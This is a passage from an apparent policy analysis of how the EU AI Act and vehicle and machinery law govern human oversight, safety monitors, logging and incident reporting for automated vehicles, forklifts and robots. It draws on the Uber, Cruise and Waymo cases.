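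The Article, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate". Providers can build oversight measures into the system, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both. A forklift's provider might fit a remote stop button and tell the warehouse to have a trained supervisor on every shift. At 5 km/h, the truck travels 2.8 metres if the supervisor takes two seconds to press the button, and another metre while braking. It would stop just short of someone standing 4 metres ahead if the supervisor was already watching that truck, but at 10 km/h it would hit them even then.

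### The Uber crash in Tempe

On 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel, ready in theory to take over. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated, and NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds. *Blind Spot*, an account from DeepLearning.AI, adds some detail. The distances here assume a steady 40 mph:

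| Time before impact | Distance | What the driving system did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 seconds | 100 metres | Detected her, but not as a pedestrian |
| 5.6 to 1.5 seconds | | Changed its classification several times and discarded her earlier movements each time |
| 1.5 seconds | 27 metres | Planned to steer around her as if she were standing still |
| 1.2 seconds | 21 metres | Calculated that a collision was imminent |
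| 0.2 seconds | 4 metres | Began to slow down and sounded an alert |

A car braking hard from 40 mph needs about 23 metres to stop, so at 1.2 seconds before impact it was already slightly too late to avoid her by braking alone. Uber's software then delayed braking for another second. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, Uber had built in this delay so that the system could check whether the danger was real, or the driver could take over. The design therefore relied on the driver when there was little a driver could do.

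Fortune (2019) reports that the driver was watching a video on a phone and that Uber had cut its crews from two people to one within the previous five months. The NTSB named the driver's inattention as the probable cause. It also blamed Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency, which is common among people who watch a machine that nearly always works.

An attentive driver would have had time to stop. One who reacted 2.5 seconds after the first detection would have covered 45 metres before braking and another 23 while braking, stopping well short of the pedestrian. Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, asked 26 people in a simulator to take back control when there was no emergency. The median driver took about 4.6 seconds, or 6.1 seconds if they had been reading, and the slowest took more than 20. People would probably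 react faster in an emergency, but the median for readers is longer than the 5.6 seconds between detection and impact in Tempe, so even an immediate alert might have come too late for a distracted driver.

Uber's car had a steering wheel, a brake pedal and a trained person in the seat, so on paper the driver could understand, override and stop it. Whether this would have been "effective" oversight under Article 14 depends on timing. A provider that relies on a person to take over should have to show that the warning comes early enough:

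warning time ≥ takeover time + time to brake or steer clear

The takeover time in this sum should be that of a slow driver, since half of all drivers are slower than the median.

### Letting a simpler controller overrule the learned one

*Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (Ullrich, Buchholz and colleagues, 2026) gives developers of driverless cars two options. Either the AI never makes an error, or a runtime monitor detects its errors and intervenes before they become catastrophic. A runtime monitor is a program or device that checks a system while it operates. Nobody can show that a learned component never makes an error, so engineers usually choose to add a monitor.

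Lui Sha's *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity* (2001) describes a well-known arrangement called Simplex, in which a complex controller normally runs the system and a simple, thoroughly checked one serves as a backup. A switch transfers control to the backup before the system reaches a state it could not recover from. On the forklift, a learned planner could do the driving while a short conventional program used data from a laser scanner to determine when to brake.

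The hard part is choosing when to switch. Let *v* be the truck's speed, *w* the speed of someone walking towards it, *a* its deceleration and *t* the delay before it brakes. The program has to intervene when the distance between them falls to:

D = (v + w)t + v²/(2a) + wv/a

The first term is the distance the truck and the person close during the delay, the second is the truck's braking distance, and the third is how far the person walks while the truck brakes. *D* is about 3.6 metres if both move at 5 km/h, the truck needs 1 metre to stop, and the delay is 0.2 seconds. The truck would stop whenever anything appeared in its path within that distance, including a pallet that the planner was about to steer around. Slowing to half speed reduces *D* to about 1.7 metres, so many designs slow the machine before they stop it.

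Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025), in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies*, note the same drawback in general terms. Replacing the AI with a traditional system at a safety threshold works for many kinds of AI, but it limits what the AI can do. They also describe predictive safety filters, which use a mathematical model to look ahead. Before each command, a typical filter checks whether the machine could still reach a safe state after carrying it out. If not, the filter changes the command as little as possible. This interferes less than a fixed threshold, but the check depends on the model's accuracy. For example, a filter whose model was built for dry floors would let the forklift go too fast on a wet one.

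The Tempe crash provides some evidence for a separate braking system. Uber's car was a Volvo with its own automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled it when Uber's software was driving so that the two systems wouldn't conflict. Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking switched on and varied how the pedestrian moved. According to the NTSB, the car avoided her in 17 of 20 simulations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These simulations are weaker evidence than an independent test because Volvo ran them on its own product, but they suggest that a system much less sophisticated than Uber's could have saved her life.

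### When stopping is dangerous

The simple controller needs a safe action to fall back on. For a forklift on a level floor, braking is usually enough. An automated car needs a minimal risk condition, the stable state it reaches when it cannot continue its trip safely. Stopping in its lane may be acceptable on a quiet street but not on a motorway in fog, in a burning tunnel or on a level crossing. The car may have to keep driving with a damaged sensor until it reaches a better place, so some sensing, steering and braking must still work after the fault that triggered the fallback.

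On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, harmed a pedestrian by moving again after it had stopped. A human driver had hit her and thrown her into the path of the Cruise car, which braked but ran her over before stopping. Its software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over to clear the lane, dragging her about 6 metres at up to 7.7 mph.

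The designers had reasonably chosen pulling over as the minimal risk condition after a side impact, but the software had wrongly classified this collision as one. The fallback needed its own check that nobody was under the car. Human drivers who know they have run someone over would normally stay put, even if they were blocking traffic.

Cruise estimated in its recall notice that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, test driving would be very unlikely to reveal the fault. Cruise could have found it in a hazard analysis by asking when the command to pull over would be unsafe.

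Remote staff can help with some decisions after a car has stopped. They view its camera feeds and indicate, for example, whether it may cross a solid line to pass a broken-down lorry. They usually send guidance rather than steer the car, because a lost connection or a half-second delay could make remote steering dangerous. Remote staff could hardly have prevented the dragging in San Francisco, which lasted only seconds.

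A fallback that depends on people also needs enough staff to respond when every vehicle needs help at once. If each of 1,000 cars asks for help once every ten hours and each request takes two minutes, three or four people are busy on average. If a power cut puts out the traffic lights and every car asks once every ten minutes, the same fleet keeps 200 people busy. In December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco caused a surge of requests to Waymo's remote staff, and some of its cars blocked junctions while they waited.

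### Whether automatic protection counts as oversight

The more natural reading of the Act is that a checked fallback controller counts towards Article 15, which mentions backup and fail-safe plans, and that Article 14 covers what people can do about the remaining risk. Article 14 oversight is meant particularly for risks that persist despite the Act's other requirements, including Article 15. A provider could argue that the controller also satisfies Article 14, because the Article allows measures "built" into the system and aims to reduce risk. But the Article also requires that "natural persons" can oversee the system, which an automatic controller does not provide by itself.

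If an authority required a person to supervise every split-second decision, providers would be tempted to hire someone who could not really intervene but could take the blame. Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". Arizona prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber, but they charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. The driver was at fault for watching a video, but Uber had designed a job in which drivers would predictably lose attention.

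Automatic protection alone would not satisfy Article 14, since a person has to notice when an autonomous forklift starts braking later or the warehouse layout changes. A sensible division would leave emergency braking to the fallback controller and give people the slower decisions, such as where the forklifts may run and when to take them out of service. The provider could list each decision in the technical file, with who or what makes it and how much time is available. Article 14 does not require such a list, but without one an inspector would struggle to judge whether the oversight is effective.

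### What the deployer has to do

The European Commission's *Article 26* requires deployers to follow the instructions for use and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters in a warehouse, where a supervisor who stops all the trucks may delay hundreds of orders. Employers must also inform workers and their representatives before using a high-risk system at the workplace.

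Deployers remain free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. If the instructions ask only for "a trained supervisor", a deployer could assign one person to twenty machines. The provider should therefore state how many machines one person can supervise and how it arrived at that number.

If a deployer has reason to think that a system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authority without undue delay and suspend use. This duty applies even if nobody has been hurt, but it depends on the deployer noticing the problem, and a deployer is unlikely to notice that a system failed to detect a worker who then stepped aside.

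### Logs that can explain an accident

Article 12 requires high-risk systems to record events automatically. The log must cover events relevant to identifying dangerous situations and substantial modifications, to the provider's monitoring after sale, and to the deployer's monitoring in use, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* shows. The Act does not prescribe how detailed a safety system's log must be.

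The Tempe investigation shows why detailed logs matter. Investigators learned that the car had tracked the pedestrian for 5.6 seconds because Uber's system had recorded what it detected and how it classified each object. A log of only braking, steering and alerts would have shown a slowdown 0.2 seconds before impact and a driver grabbing the wheel, and investigators could have concluded that the car had detected her too late.

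Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and at least six months. This minimum is short for rare faults. If a forklift's detector fails to detect a person for two seconds about once a year, a six-month log will often contain one example or none, too few to reveal a pattern. Keeping every image would be expensive and would intrude on workers' privacy. A provider could instead keep a few seconds of detailed data around each sudden stop, override or disagreement between sensors, and only summary figures for the rest.

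### Monitoring after sale

Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse data on how their systems perform throughout their lifetime, to check whether the systems still meet the Act's requirements. Providers must follow the monitoring plan in their technical documentation. In July 2026 the European Union removed the Commission's power to impose a template for this plan, to give providers more flexibility, and asked it to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027. That deadline is three months before the obligations for infrastructure begin, so suppliers will have to either design their monitoring before they see the guidance or rush to finish it afterwards.

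A useful plan would connect each measurement to a decision, because otherwise a company can collect data for years and never act on them. For the forklift, the provider might have every site report how often the laser scanner stops the truck for a person the camera missed. If the figure doubles at one site, the provider investigates. If it passes a limit set in advance, the trucks there run at half speed until somebody finds the cause.

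The exemption in Article 111(2) for systems already on the market also covers monitoring and accident reports. If a private grid operator keeps using an exempt controller, the Act does not require the supplier to monitor it or report accidents unless its design changes significantly.

### Reporting serious incidents

When a high-risk system seriously harms someone or something, Article 73 requires its provider to tell the authority in the member state where it happened. European Commission's *Article 73* gives these deadlines, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident:

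| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement, which harms people's collective interests in several member states | 2 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights obligations | 15 days |

The provider can send an incomplete report first, but it must then investigate, assess the risk and take corrective action. The authority has seven days from the notification to take appropriate measures.

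A near miss does not count as a serious incident, even if the system failed just as badly as it would have in a fatal accident. For example, a forklift's detector might miss a worker, who escapes injury only because a colleague pulls her aside. The authority might still hear about the failure, because Article 20 requires a provider to inform the authority once it knows that its system presents a risk. But the provider is the first to judge whether one near miss reveals such a risk.

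The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats the AI as the cause of harm if the harm would probably not have happened without the malfunction, even if the link is indirect. It excludes harm that results from "unexpected errors by the system-users". A company in Uber's position should not be able to use this exclusion to blame the distracted driver, because complacency is among the most predictable errors that a supervisor can make, and Article 14 itself warns of automation bias. A final version of the guidance should make this explicit.

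The draft is also confusing about infrastructure. It defines an irreversible disruption narrowly, with examples such as a substation that would take years to replace, so even a large blackout may not qualify if the power comes back. It also states that under Article 73, suppliers of AI for power, water and traffic need to report only breaches of fundamental rights, because two other EU laws already require reports of major disruptions within 24 hours. But those laws mainly bind the utility and may not cover the AI supplier, and Article 73(9) limits reporting only for providers that have equivalent duties themselves. An earlier paragraph of the draft even says that a supplier should treat a disruption as a serious incident if it learns that a utility has reported it. Until the Commission resolves this, a supplier would be wise to report such disruptions.

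### Preserving the evidence

Investigators want a system left unchanged after an accident, even though the public wants a fast fix. Under Article 73(6), the provider must inform the authorities before any investigation that alters the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. The draft guidance applies this broadly, to updating software, changing logs and overwriting training data.

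The provider only has to inform the authorities, not wait for their approval. It can also save a complete copy of the old software, the model and the logs before installing a correction. Preserving the original state is much easier for software than for a broken valve, and it allows investigators to run both versions on the same recorded data. Uber did something similar after the Tempe crash. Fortune reported that Uber told the NTSB its revised software would have identified the pedestrian correctly and begun braking more than four seconds before the impact. Such a replay can show that the developers corrected the failure behind one accident, but it provides little evidence that the new software would prevent a different one.

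### When an update needs a new assessment

A correction to a high-risk system requires a new conformity assessment under Article 43(4) if it is a substantial modification. Article 3(23) defines this as a change after sale that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial conformity assessment, and that either affects compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or alters the intended purpose. Under Article 25, anyone other than the provider who substantially modifies a high-risk system takes over the provider's duties.

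Suppose the supplier of a camera system that protects workers at a power station retrains the detector on images of crouching workers. Whether it needs a new assessment depends largely on what it wrote before the first sale:

- If the technical file described this kind of retraining, with fixed tests that every new version must pass, the update was planned and is not substantial.
- If the file did not mention retraining and the new version detects fewer people on ladders, compliance is affected and the supplier needs a new assessment.
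- If the file did not mention retraining and the new version is better in every test, the answer is unclear, because the definition does not say whether an improvement "affects" compliance.

The last case is likely to be common. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a June 2026 paper from the Brussels think tank CERRE, reported that the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Those guidelines should protect improvements that pass tests agreed in advance; otherwise, suppliers have a reason to postpone safety fixes.

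Planning changes in advance does not help owners of older systems. The Act's preamble treats a "significant change" to a system exempt under Article 111(2) as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. But the supplier of an exempt system had no opportunity to record planned changes, because the system never had an initial assessment under the Act.

Engineers divide a system into modules with fixed interfaces so that they can replace one module without checking the whole system again, as long as the new module meets its specification. Ullrich and colleagues warn that this approach breaks down as the modules in driverless cars become more dependent on each other. For example, the planning module may direct the camera module to focus on a junction, and what the camera module detects there changes the plan. An update to either module can then alter the other's behaviour even though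 every message between them remains valid.

### What Cruise told the regulators

Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to investigate, reported in January 2024 that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators on 3 October. At those meetings, staff played or tried to play a video of the crash, sometimes over a poor internet connection. They did not mention the dragging because they meant the video to show it. California's Department of Motor Vehicles maintained that Cruise had shown it only the part up to the first stop, but Cruise disputed this.

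The department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and within days the company halted driverless operations across the United States. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they behaved after a collision. It later paid a $1.5 million penalty to the federal road safety regulator for incomplete crash reports, and a $500,000 criminal fine after admitting it had submitted a false report to influence a federal investigation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

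Cruise's monitoring had therefore worked, at least in that the company had the video and understood it within hours, but the company did not tell regulators everything it knew. A reporting deadline would not have prevented this, because Cruise contacted them within a day. The regulators needed the full video, the underlying data and a plain written account of every movement the car made after the first impact. Article 73 also leaves the initial account to the provider, although the provider must cooperate with the authorities while it investigates.

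### Waymo's freeway pause and recalls

On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered a stretch closed for construction and one had tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides nationwide, for the second time that year, but its cars continued to run on city streets. Fortune reported these events that month, along with Waymo's statement that they had caused no collisions or injuries. By the end of the month, Waymo had also issued two safety recalls on the same day, one of them without a fix, according to the car news site Carscoops.

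In the United States, a recall is a formal notice of a safety defect, and the remedy is often a software update. A recall without a remedy still has some value because it puts the defect on the public record while engineers work on it. In the meantime, an operator can narrow the operational design domain, as the freeway pause did. The pause is also a good example of human oversight at a manageable speed, since officials and managers could decide within days to keep the cars off freeways, although nobody could have supervised every lane change.

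The pause also shows the limits of monitoring safety by crash statistics. Waymo's cars have far fewer injury crashes than human drivers, and entering a closed road without hitting anyone does not change their crash rate. A company has to track such events separately, because a car that enters another closed road could hit workers there.

### How far these duties would reach a car in Europe

If the Cruise accident happened in Europe after August 2028, the pedestrian's injuries would easily meet the definition of serious harm. Article 73 would still not apply. The Commission's draft guidance confirms that AI in cars is outside the Act's reporting regime, as part of the wider limits on Section B products. The duties in this section reach the three sectors very differently:

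| Duty | Infrastructure | Machinery | Cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logging and human oversight (Articles 12 and 14) | Direct | Through additions to the machinery regulation | The Commission must take them into account in new vehicle rules |
| Keeping logs (provider, Article 19) | Direct | Through the same additions | Not included |
| Deployer's duties (Article 26) | Direct | Not included | Not included |
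| Monitoring after sale (Article 72) | Direct | Through the same additions | Not included |
| Incident reports (Article 73) | Direct, but perhaps only for fundamental rights | Through the same additions | Not included |

When the European Union moved machinery to Section B, it told the Commission to carry over the rules on keeping logs, monitoring and incident reports. It gave no such instruction for cars, where the Commission has to consider only Articles 8 to 15. If a forklift dragged a worker, the incident would therefore come under rules modelled on the Act, but a robotaxi dragging a pedestrian would come under the separate reporting rules in vehicle law. Waymo's freeway events, which harmed nobody, would not have been serious incidents under Article 73 even if that article had applied.

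## Approving automated vehicles for the road

The maker of a driverless car needs type approval, which means that a public authority certifies the type of vehicle under vehicle law before anyone can sell it. The Act's requirements for high-risk AI systems do not bind the maker directly, because vehicle law is in Section B of Annex I.

### What the Commission has to "take into account"

Article 107 of the Act amends Regulation (EU) 2018/858, the framework for type approval. Article 109 amends Regulation (EU) 2019/2144, which sets safety requirements for vehicles. Under both amendments, the Commission must take Articles 8 to 15 of the Act into account when it adopts certain detailed rules on AI safety components. This duty applies from 27 July 2026.

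The duty is weaker than the one for machinery, where the Commission's rules must reflect the Act's requirements by August 2028. The duty for cars has no deadline and arises only when the Commission chooses to adopt a new rule. According to the preamble to the Omnibus, when the Commission carries out the same duty in aviation, it should respect the sector's technical features and not interfere with existing authorities and approval procedures.

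The Commission can therefore depart from a requirement that does not suit vehicles, but it probably cannot ignore the requirements altogether. It must state its reasons for any rule it adopts, and a member state or the Parliament could ask the Court of Justice to annul a rule if the Commission had plainly never considered the Act.

So far the duty has had no visible effect on automated cars. The European Commission changed the rules for them in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), adopted on 3 March, and *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/1188* (2026), adopted on 23 March. It adopted both before the duty applied, and neither preamble mentions the AI Act.

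### Type approval step by step

The main rules for driverless vehicles are in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). They cover vehicles that carry people or goods within a predefined area, as robotaxis do, vehicles that drive a fixed route between two hubs, and valet parking. They do not cover a private car that drives itself wherever its owner wants to go. Approval works as follows:

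1. **Application.** The maker describes the driving system and its operational design domain, and declares that the vehicle is free of unreasonable risk.
2. **Safety concept.** The maker explains how the design keeps people safe, both when something fails and when everything works. It supports this with a hazard analysis, for which the rules suggest methods such as fault trees and STPA. Assessors make spot checks to see whether the argument is "understandable and logical" and whether the maker built what it described.
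3. **Audit.** The authority audits the maker's safety management system, the procedures by which the company designs, tests, monitors and updates its vehicles. A certificate lasts at most three years. If it expires or the authority withdraws it, the vehicle can lose its approval too.
4. **Tests.** The authority carries out or witnesses tests on a track and on the road. It chooses the speeds and other details, and it can introduce faults on purpose. The maker can add simulations if it shows that they are realistic, but they cannot replace the physical tests.
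5. **Reporting.** After approval, the maker monitors the vehicles in service and reports to the authorities.

The documents in the second step amount to a safety case. Someone outside the company has to examine it before the vehicle goes on sale, which is not required for most AI used in infrastructure. The authority also has to find the remaining risk acceptable, but the manufacturer stays responsible for safety throughout the vehicle's life.

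Member states still regulate traffic and local transport services, so approval does not give a robotaxi the right to operate in every European city. The certificate lists the countries and areas for which the maker has declared that the system follows local traffic rules.

### A figure for acceptable risk

Unlike the Act, these rules define unreasonable risk, as a higher risk to occupants and other road users than a manually driven vehicle poses in comparable services and situations. A footnote suggests a target of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour of operation, based on EU accident data for buses, coaches, trucks and cars. Manufacturers may use another measure if they can justify it.

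At an average of 25 mph, the target equals one death in 250 million miles, less than half the American rate that Kalra and Paddock used. A maker could not demonstrate this before approval through road testing alone. By the basic bound, it would need about 30 million hours of driving without a death, which would take 1,500 cars running day and night more than two years. The footnote gives makers and authorities a common target, but the evidence that a vehicle meets it has to come mainly from hazard analysis, scenario tests and simulation.

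The maker also has to show that the system does not increase risk in each safety-relevant scenario. This answers much of Koopman and Widen's objection to averages. In the imaginary city where automated cars saved many occupants but killed more pedestrians, the cars would pass the overall test but fail the one for scenarios with pedestrians. The protection depends on how finely the maker divides the scenarios, because a single "pedestrian crossing" scenario may hide a problem with pedestrians who use wheelchairs.

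If a life-threatening accident is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by personal characteristics such as age. It also may not put the lives of people inside the vehicle above those of people outside.

Some of the specific requirements are modest. At up to 60 km/h, the car must avoid hitting a pedestrian in clear view who crosses at no more than 5 km/h. If something hides the pedestrian, the car only has to reduce its speed at impact by 20 km/h, so a car travelling at 50 km/h could hit someone at 30 km/h and still comply. The rule on avoiding collisions also doesn't cover a child who runs into the road, because children run faster than 5 km/h. A maker that only met these minimum requirements would struggle to show that its car was as safe as a careful driver.

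### When another car cuts in

UN Regulation 157 applies to cars that keep their lane and control their speed on motorways but may ask the driver to take over. The car must avoid any collision that is reasonably foreseeable and preventable. To decide what is preventable, the regulation uses a model of a "competent and careful" human driver. The modelled driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise the danger, 0.75 seconds to start braking and another 0.6 seconds to reach full braking at about 7.6 m/s².

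Both this regulation and the EU's rules for driverless vehicles also have a formula for cut-ins. Let *v* be how much faster the automated car is going than the car that cuts in, *b* its maximum braking, *r* its reaction time and *s* the time it takes to build up full braking. It must avoid a collision if the time to collision, measured when the other car is 30 cm into its lane, is more than:

t = v/(2b) + r + s/2

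The first term is the time the gap must allow for braking itself. The other two allow for the delay before the brakes take full effect. Only half the build-up time counts because the car is already slowing during it.

Take a robotaxi driving at 50 km/h when a car moves in front of it at 30 km/h. The difference is 5.56 m/s, and the EU rules assume braking of 6 m/s², a reaction time of 0.1 seconds and a build-up of 0.3 seconds:

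t = 5.56/12 + 0.1 + 0.15 = 0.71 seconds

In that time the robotaxi would close a gap of about 4 metres, so it must avoid the collision if the other car leaves more room than that. The same difference in speed gives these results under the other assumptions:

| Vehicle or driver | Time to collision | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Robotaxi with belted passengers | 0.71 seconds | 4.0 metres |
| Lane-keeping car under Regulation 157 | 0.81 seconds | 4.5 metres |
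| Modelled human driver | about 1.1 seconds | 6.2 metres |
| Shuttle with standing passengers | 1.32 seconds | 7.3 metres |

The modelled human driver starts to react earlier, when the other car drifts more than about 0.4 metres from the centre of its lane. The figure in the table assumes that the car then takes 0.7 seconds to get 0.3 metres across the line. On that assumption, the robotaxi has to avoid some collisions that the modelled driver could not.

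Hard braking could throw the shuttle's standing passengers to the floor, so the formula gives the shuttle more leeway when a vehicle cuts in, assuming it brakes at only 2.4 m/s². For pedestrians and cyclists, the formula assumes 6 m/s², which puts the passengers at more risk to protect people who are more exposed.

The EU formula applies in all weather, but only if the other road user was visible for at least 0.72 seconds before cutting in. A car on ice cannot brake at close to 6 m/s², so the manufacturer must either exclude icy roads from the operating domain or make the car drive slowly enough to compensate.

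### What the maker reports after approval

The maker must report certain collisions without delay if the automated system was driving. These include any that leave someone needing medical help, set off an airbag or cause damage above a threshold that the rules do not specify. Vehicle law is stricter here than Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers only serious injuries and allows up to 15 days to report them.

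Makers must also report some events in which nobody gets hurt. If a car drives outside its operational design domain or fails to reach a minimal risk condition when it should, and the maker needs to correct the problem, the maker has a month to report it. The maker of a European robotaxi that drove into a closed section of motorway, as Waymo's did in California, would therefore probably have to report it if closed roads were outside the car's domain.

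Every year the maker also reports totals for each type of event, per hour or per kilometre. These figures would let authorities compare companies, which is impossible in the United States while most operators keep their mileage private. But the rules require the approval authority to share the figures only with other authorities and the Commission, so outside researchers may never see them.

The rules might not have prevented the dragging in San Francisco. After an accident, the system must aim to stop and reach a minimal risk condition. It may resume normal operation only when its own checks, an operator or both confirm that the vehicle is in a safe state. The Cruise car was pulling over to reach its minimal risk condition, not resuming its trip, and a check of its brakes and sensors might not have revealed anyone underneath.

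Under the EU rules, remote staff may not steer an automated vehicle. They may tell it to stop, confirm a manoeuvre that it proposes while stationary, or ask it to move to a nearby place at up to 6 km/h, but the system must do the driving.

### Limits on numbers

Since 2022, driverless vehicles have been eligible for EU approval only under a small-series scheme, which allows 1,500 registrations of each type a year. The Commission had planned to adopt requirements for unlimited production by July 2024. For comparison, private robotaxi fleets in China and the United States totalled about 8,000 vehicles in 2025, according to International Energy Agency figures in The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026). The EU limit allows a service in several cities but rules out mass production.

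In March 2026 the Commission moved to allow unlimited production, but only for valet parking. Regulation 2026/481, in force since 24 March, added technical requirements, and Regulation 2026/1188 put valet parking on the list of systems that mass-produced vehicles may have. A car may not exceed 30 km/h while parking itself. The collision standard is higher than on the road, because the car must avoid every collision with people or obstacles in its direction of travel, including those that suddenly cross its path.

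In these tests, the maker specifies the size of the "smallest relevant object", which the European Commission defines as the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. If a system can detect a standing six-year-old but not a crawling toddler, the maker could specify an object the size of the six-year-old and pass. The authority can demand further tests, and the general rules call for special attention to children and prams, but a fixed minimum size would be safer.

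### Driver assistance

UN Regulation 171 covers systems that steer, brake and accelerate while the driver watches the road and remains responsible. Manufacturers do not have to fit such a system, but any system they fit must comply. Regulation 2026/1188 added these systems to the list for mass-produced vehicles as well.

Because the driver is the main safeguard, Regulation 171 requires the car to monitor whether the driver is paying attention and to warn them if not. This addresses the kind of inattention behind the Tempe crash.

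### The global rules of June 2026

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body, adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving. It held two votes because countries belong to different agreements. Members of a 1958 agreement, including the EU, Japan and the United Kingdom, accept each other's approvals under the regulations they both apply. The United States, Canada and China belong instead to a 1998 agreement, which has no mutual recognition. They were among 13 countries that voted to add the same requirements to the 1998 agreement.

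The version under the 1958 agreement will be UN Regulation 185, according to the regulatory database GlobalAutoRegs (2026). It was not yet in force in early December. An official of the forum's working party told AFP that he expected it to take effect in January 2027. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported a wait of only about a month, but January is more plausible because members of the 1958 agreement have six months to object to a new regulation.

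Manufacturers will need an audited safety management system, credible tests, a device that records safety data and continuous monitoring in service. Their systems must drive at least as well as a competent human. In *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), the law firm Sidley explains that the January draft relies on a safety case rather than a single measure of performance. Authorities in different countries could therefore demand different amounts of evidence and still have to accept each other's approvals. Guidance on interpretation is meant to reduce this problem, and a draft was due to go back to the working party in September, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

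The forum also amended about 90 older regulations so that they work for vehicles without a steering wheel or pedals. None of this automatically removes the EU's limit of 1,500. The Commission had to add driver assistance to the list for mass-produced vehicles even though a UN regulation already existed, and it will probably have to do the same for driverless cars.

That step would be the first important test of the duty to take the AI Act into account, but the text of the UN regulation is already settled. If the Commission added its own approval requirements, for example on training data, it would find it hard to accept Japanese approvals that did not cover them. The EU could instead propose an amendment to the UN regulation, which would take longer but would also apply to imported cars.

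### How vehicle law compares with Articles 9 to 15

The table compares the Act with Regulation 2022/1426, the most detailed of these rules:

| Article of the Act | What vehicle law requires | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 9. Risk management | Hazard analysis, audit of the maker, and no more risk than with human drivers | Stricter on safety, but does not cover fundamental rights in general |
| 10. Data | A description of data processing if the system keeps learning, and checks on simulation data | Mostly missing |
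| 11. Documentation | A file with a safety argument, which the authority assesses | Stricter |
| 12. Logs | Records of 17 types of event, with time, place and software version | More specific |
| 13. Information | An operating manual for owners, passengers, operators and authorities | Matched |
| 14. Human oversight | A way for passengers to request a stop, and operators if the safety concept needs them | Partly matched |
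| 15. Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Numerical limits for some scenarios, tests with faults, and UN rules on cybersecurity and updates | Stricter |

The logging rules specify precisely which events to record but do not require a record of what the system detected beforehand. In the Tempe crash, a log that met only these rules might have recorded little more than the collision, and nothing about the seconds when the software was tracking the pedestrian.

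The largest gap is in data. The authority can examine how the maker developed the system, but no rule requires the maker to use representative training images or check them for bias. In 2024, Ullrich and colleagues found that AI safety standards for cars lagged behind general AI standards in accounting for how much these systems depend on data. ISO/PAS 8800 has since given car makers guidance on this. But Regulation 2022/1426 requires assessors to be competent in ISO 26262 and the SOTIF standard, neither of which was written mainly for machine learning. The regulation does not mention expertise in AI.

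Track tests use standard dummies, so they are unlikely to show whether a car detects some groups of people less reliably than others. A car could brake for every dummy and still detect people with darker skin less reliably at dusk. The ban on weighing people by personal characteristics does not address this, because it concerns how the car chooses between people it has detected. The Commission could address much of the problem by requiring makers to report detection rates for different groups and conditions, with enough examples of each to make the results meaningful.

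Other fundamental rights get little attention. Vehicles that rely on remote staff must have cameras that show the passengers and the surroundings, so a robotaxi fleet can record a lot about who goes where. EU data protection law applies to those recordings, but the type-approval authority does not have to judge whether the maker could have designed a less intrusive system.

### The same route in aviation

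Article 108 of the Act gives the Commission a similar duty when it writes aviation rules. The Omnibus extended this duty to seven more articles of the aviation regulation, as *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* explains. The EU Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) had already proposed its first detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in November 2025, so regulators have begun to turn the Act's requirements into technical rules for aviation. Car makers have more detailed rules on how an automated vehicle must behave, but the EU has proposed nothing comparable on how they should develop the AI inside it.

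## Industrial robots and the machinery regulation

Most industrial robots, unlike driverless cars, do not need approval from a public authority. Under EU machinery law, the manufacturer usually assesses its own product, declares that it complies and attaches the CE mark. The current law is a 2006 directive, which the European Commission (2021) described as intentionally technology neutral. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023) replaces it on 20 January 2027 and has specific rules on machine learning. Some older guides give the date as 14 January, a mistake the EU corrected in July 2023, as IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* explains. Both laws set general safety goals and leave most of the technical detail to standards.

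### Making a robot cell safe

In one example, a robot arm lifts metal parts out of trays and loads them into a milling machine, while a worker brings full trays and removes empty ones. The arm, its gripper, the milling machine and the protective equipment around them form a robot cell. ISO 12100, the general standard for designing safe machinery, sets the same order of measures as Article 9 of the Act. The designer would first try to change the design, for example by using a conveyor to bring the trays so that the worker never comes near the arm, or by choosing a lighter, slower arm. The designer would then add safeguards, such as a fence with a gate that stops the robot when it opens, and finally provide warnings and training.

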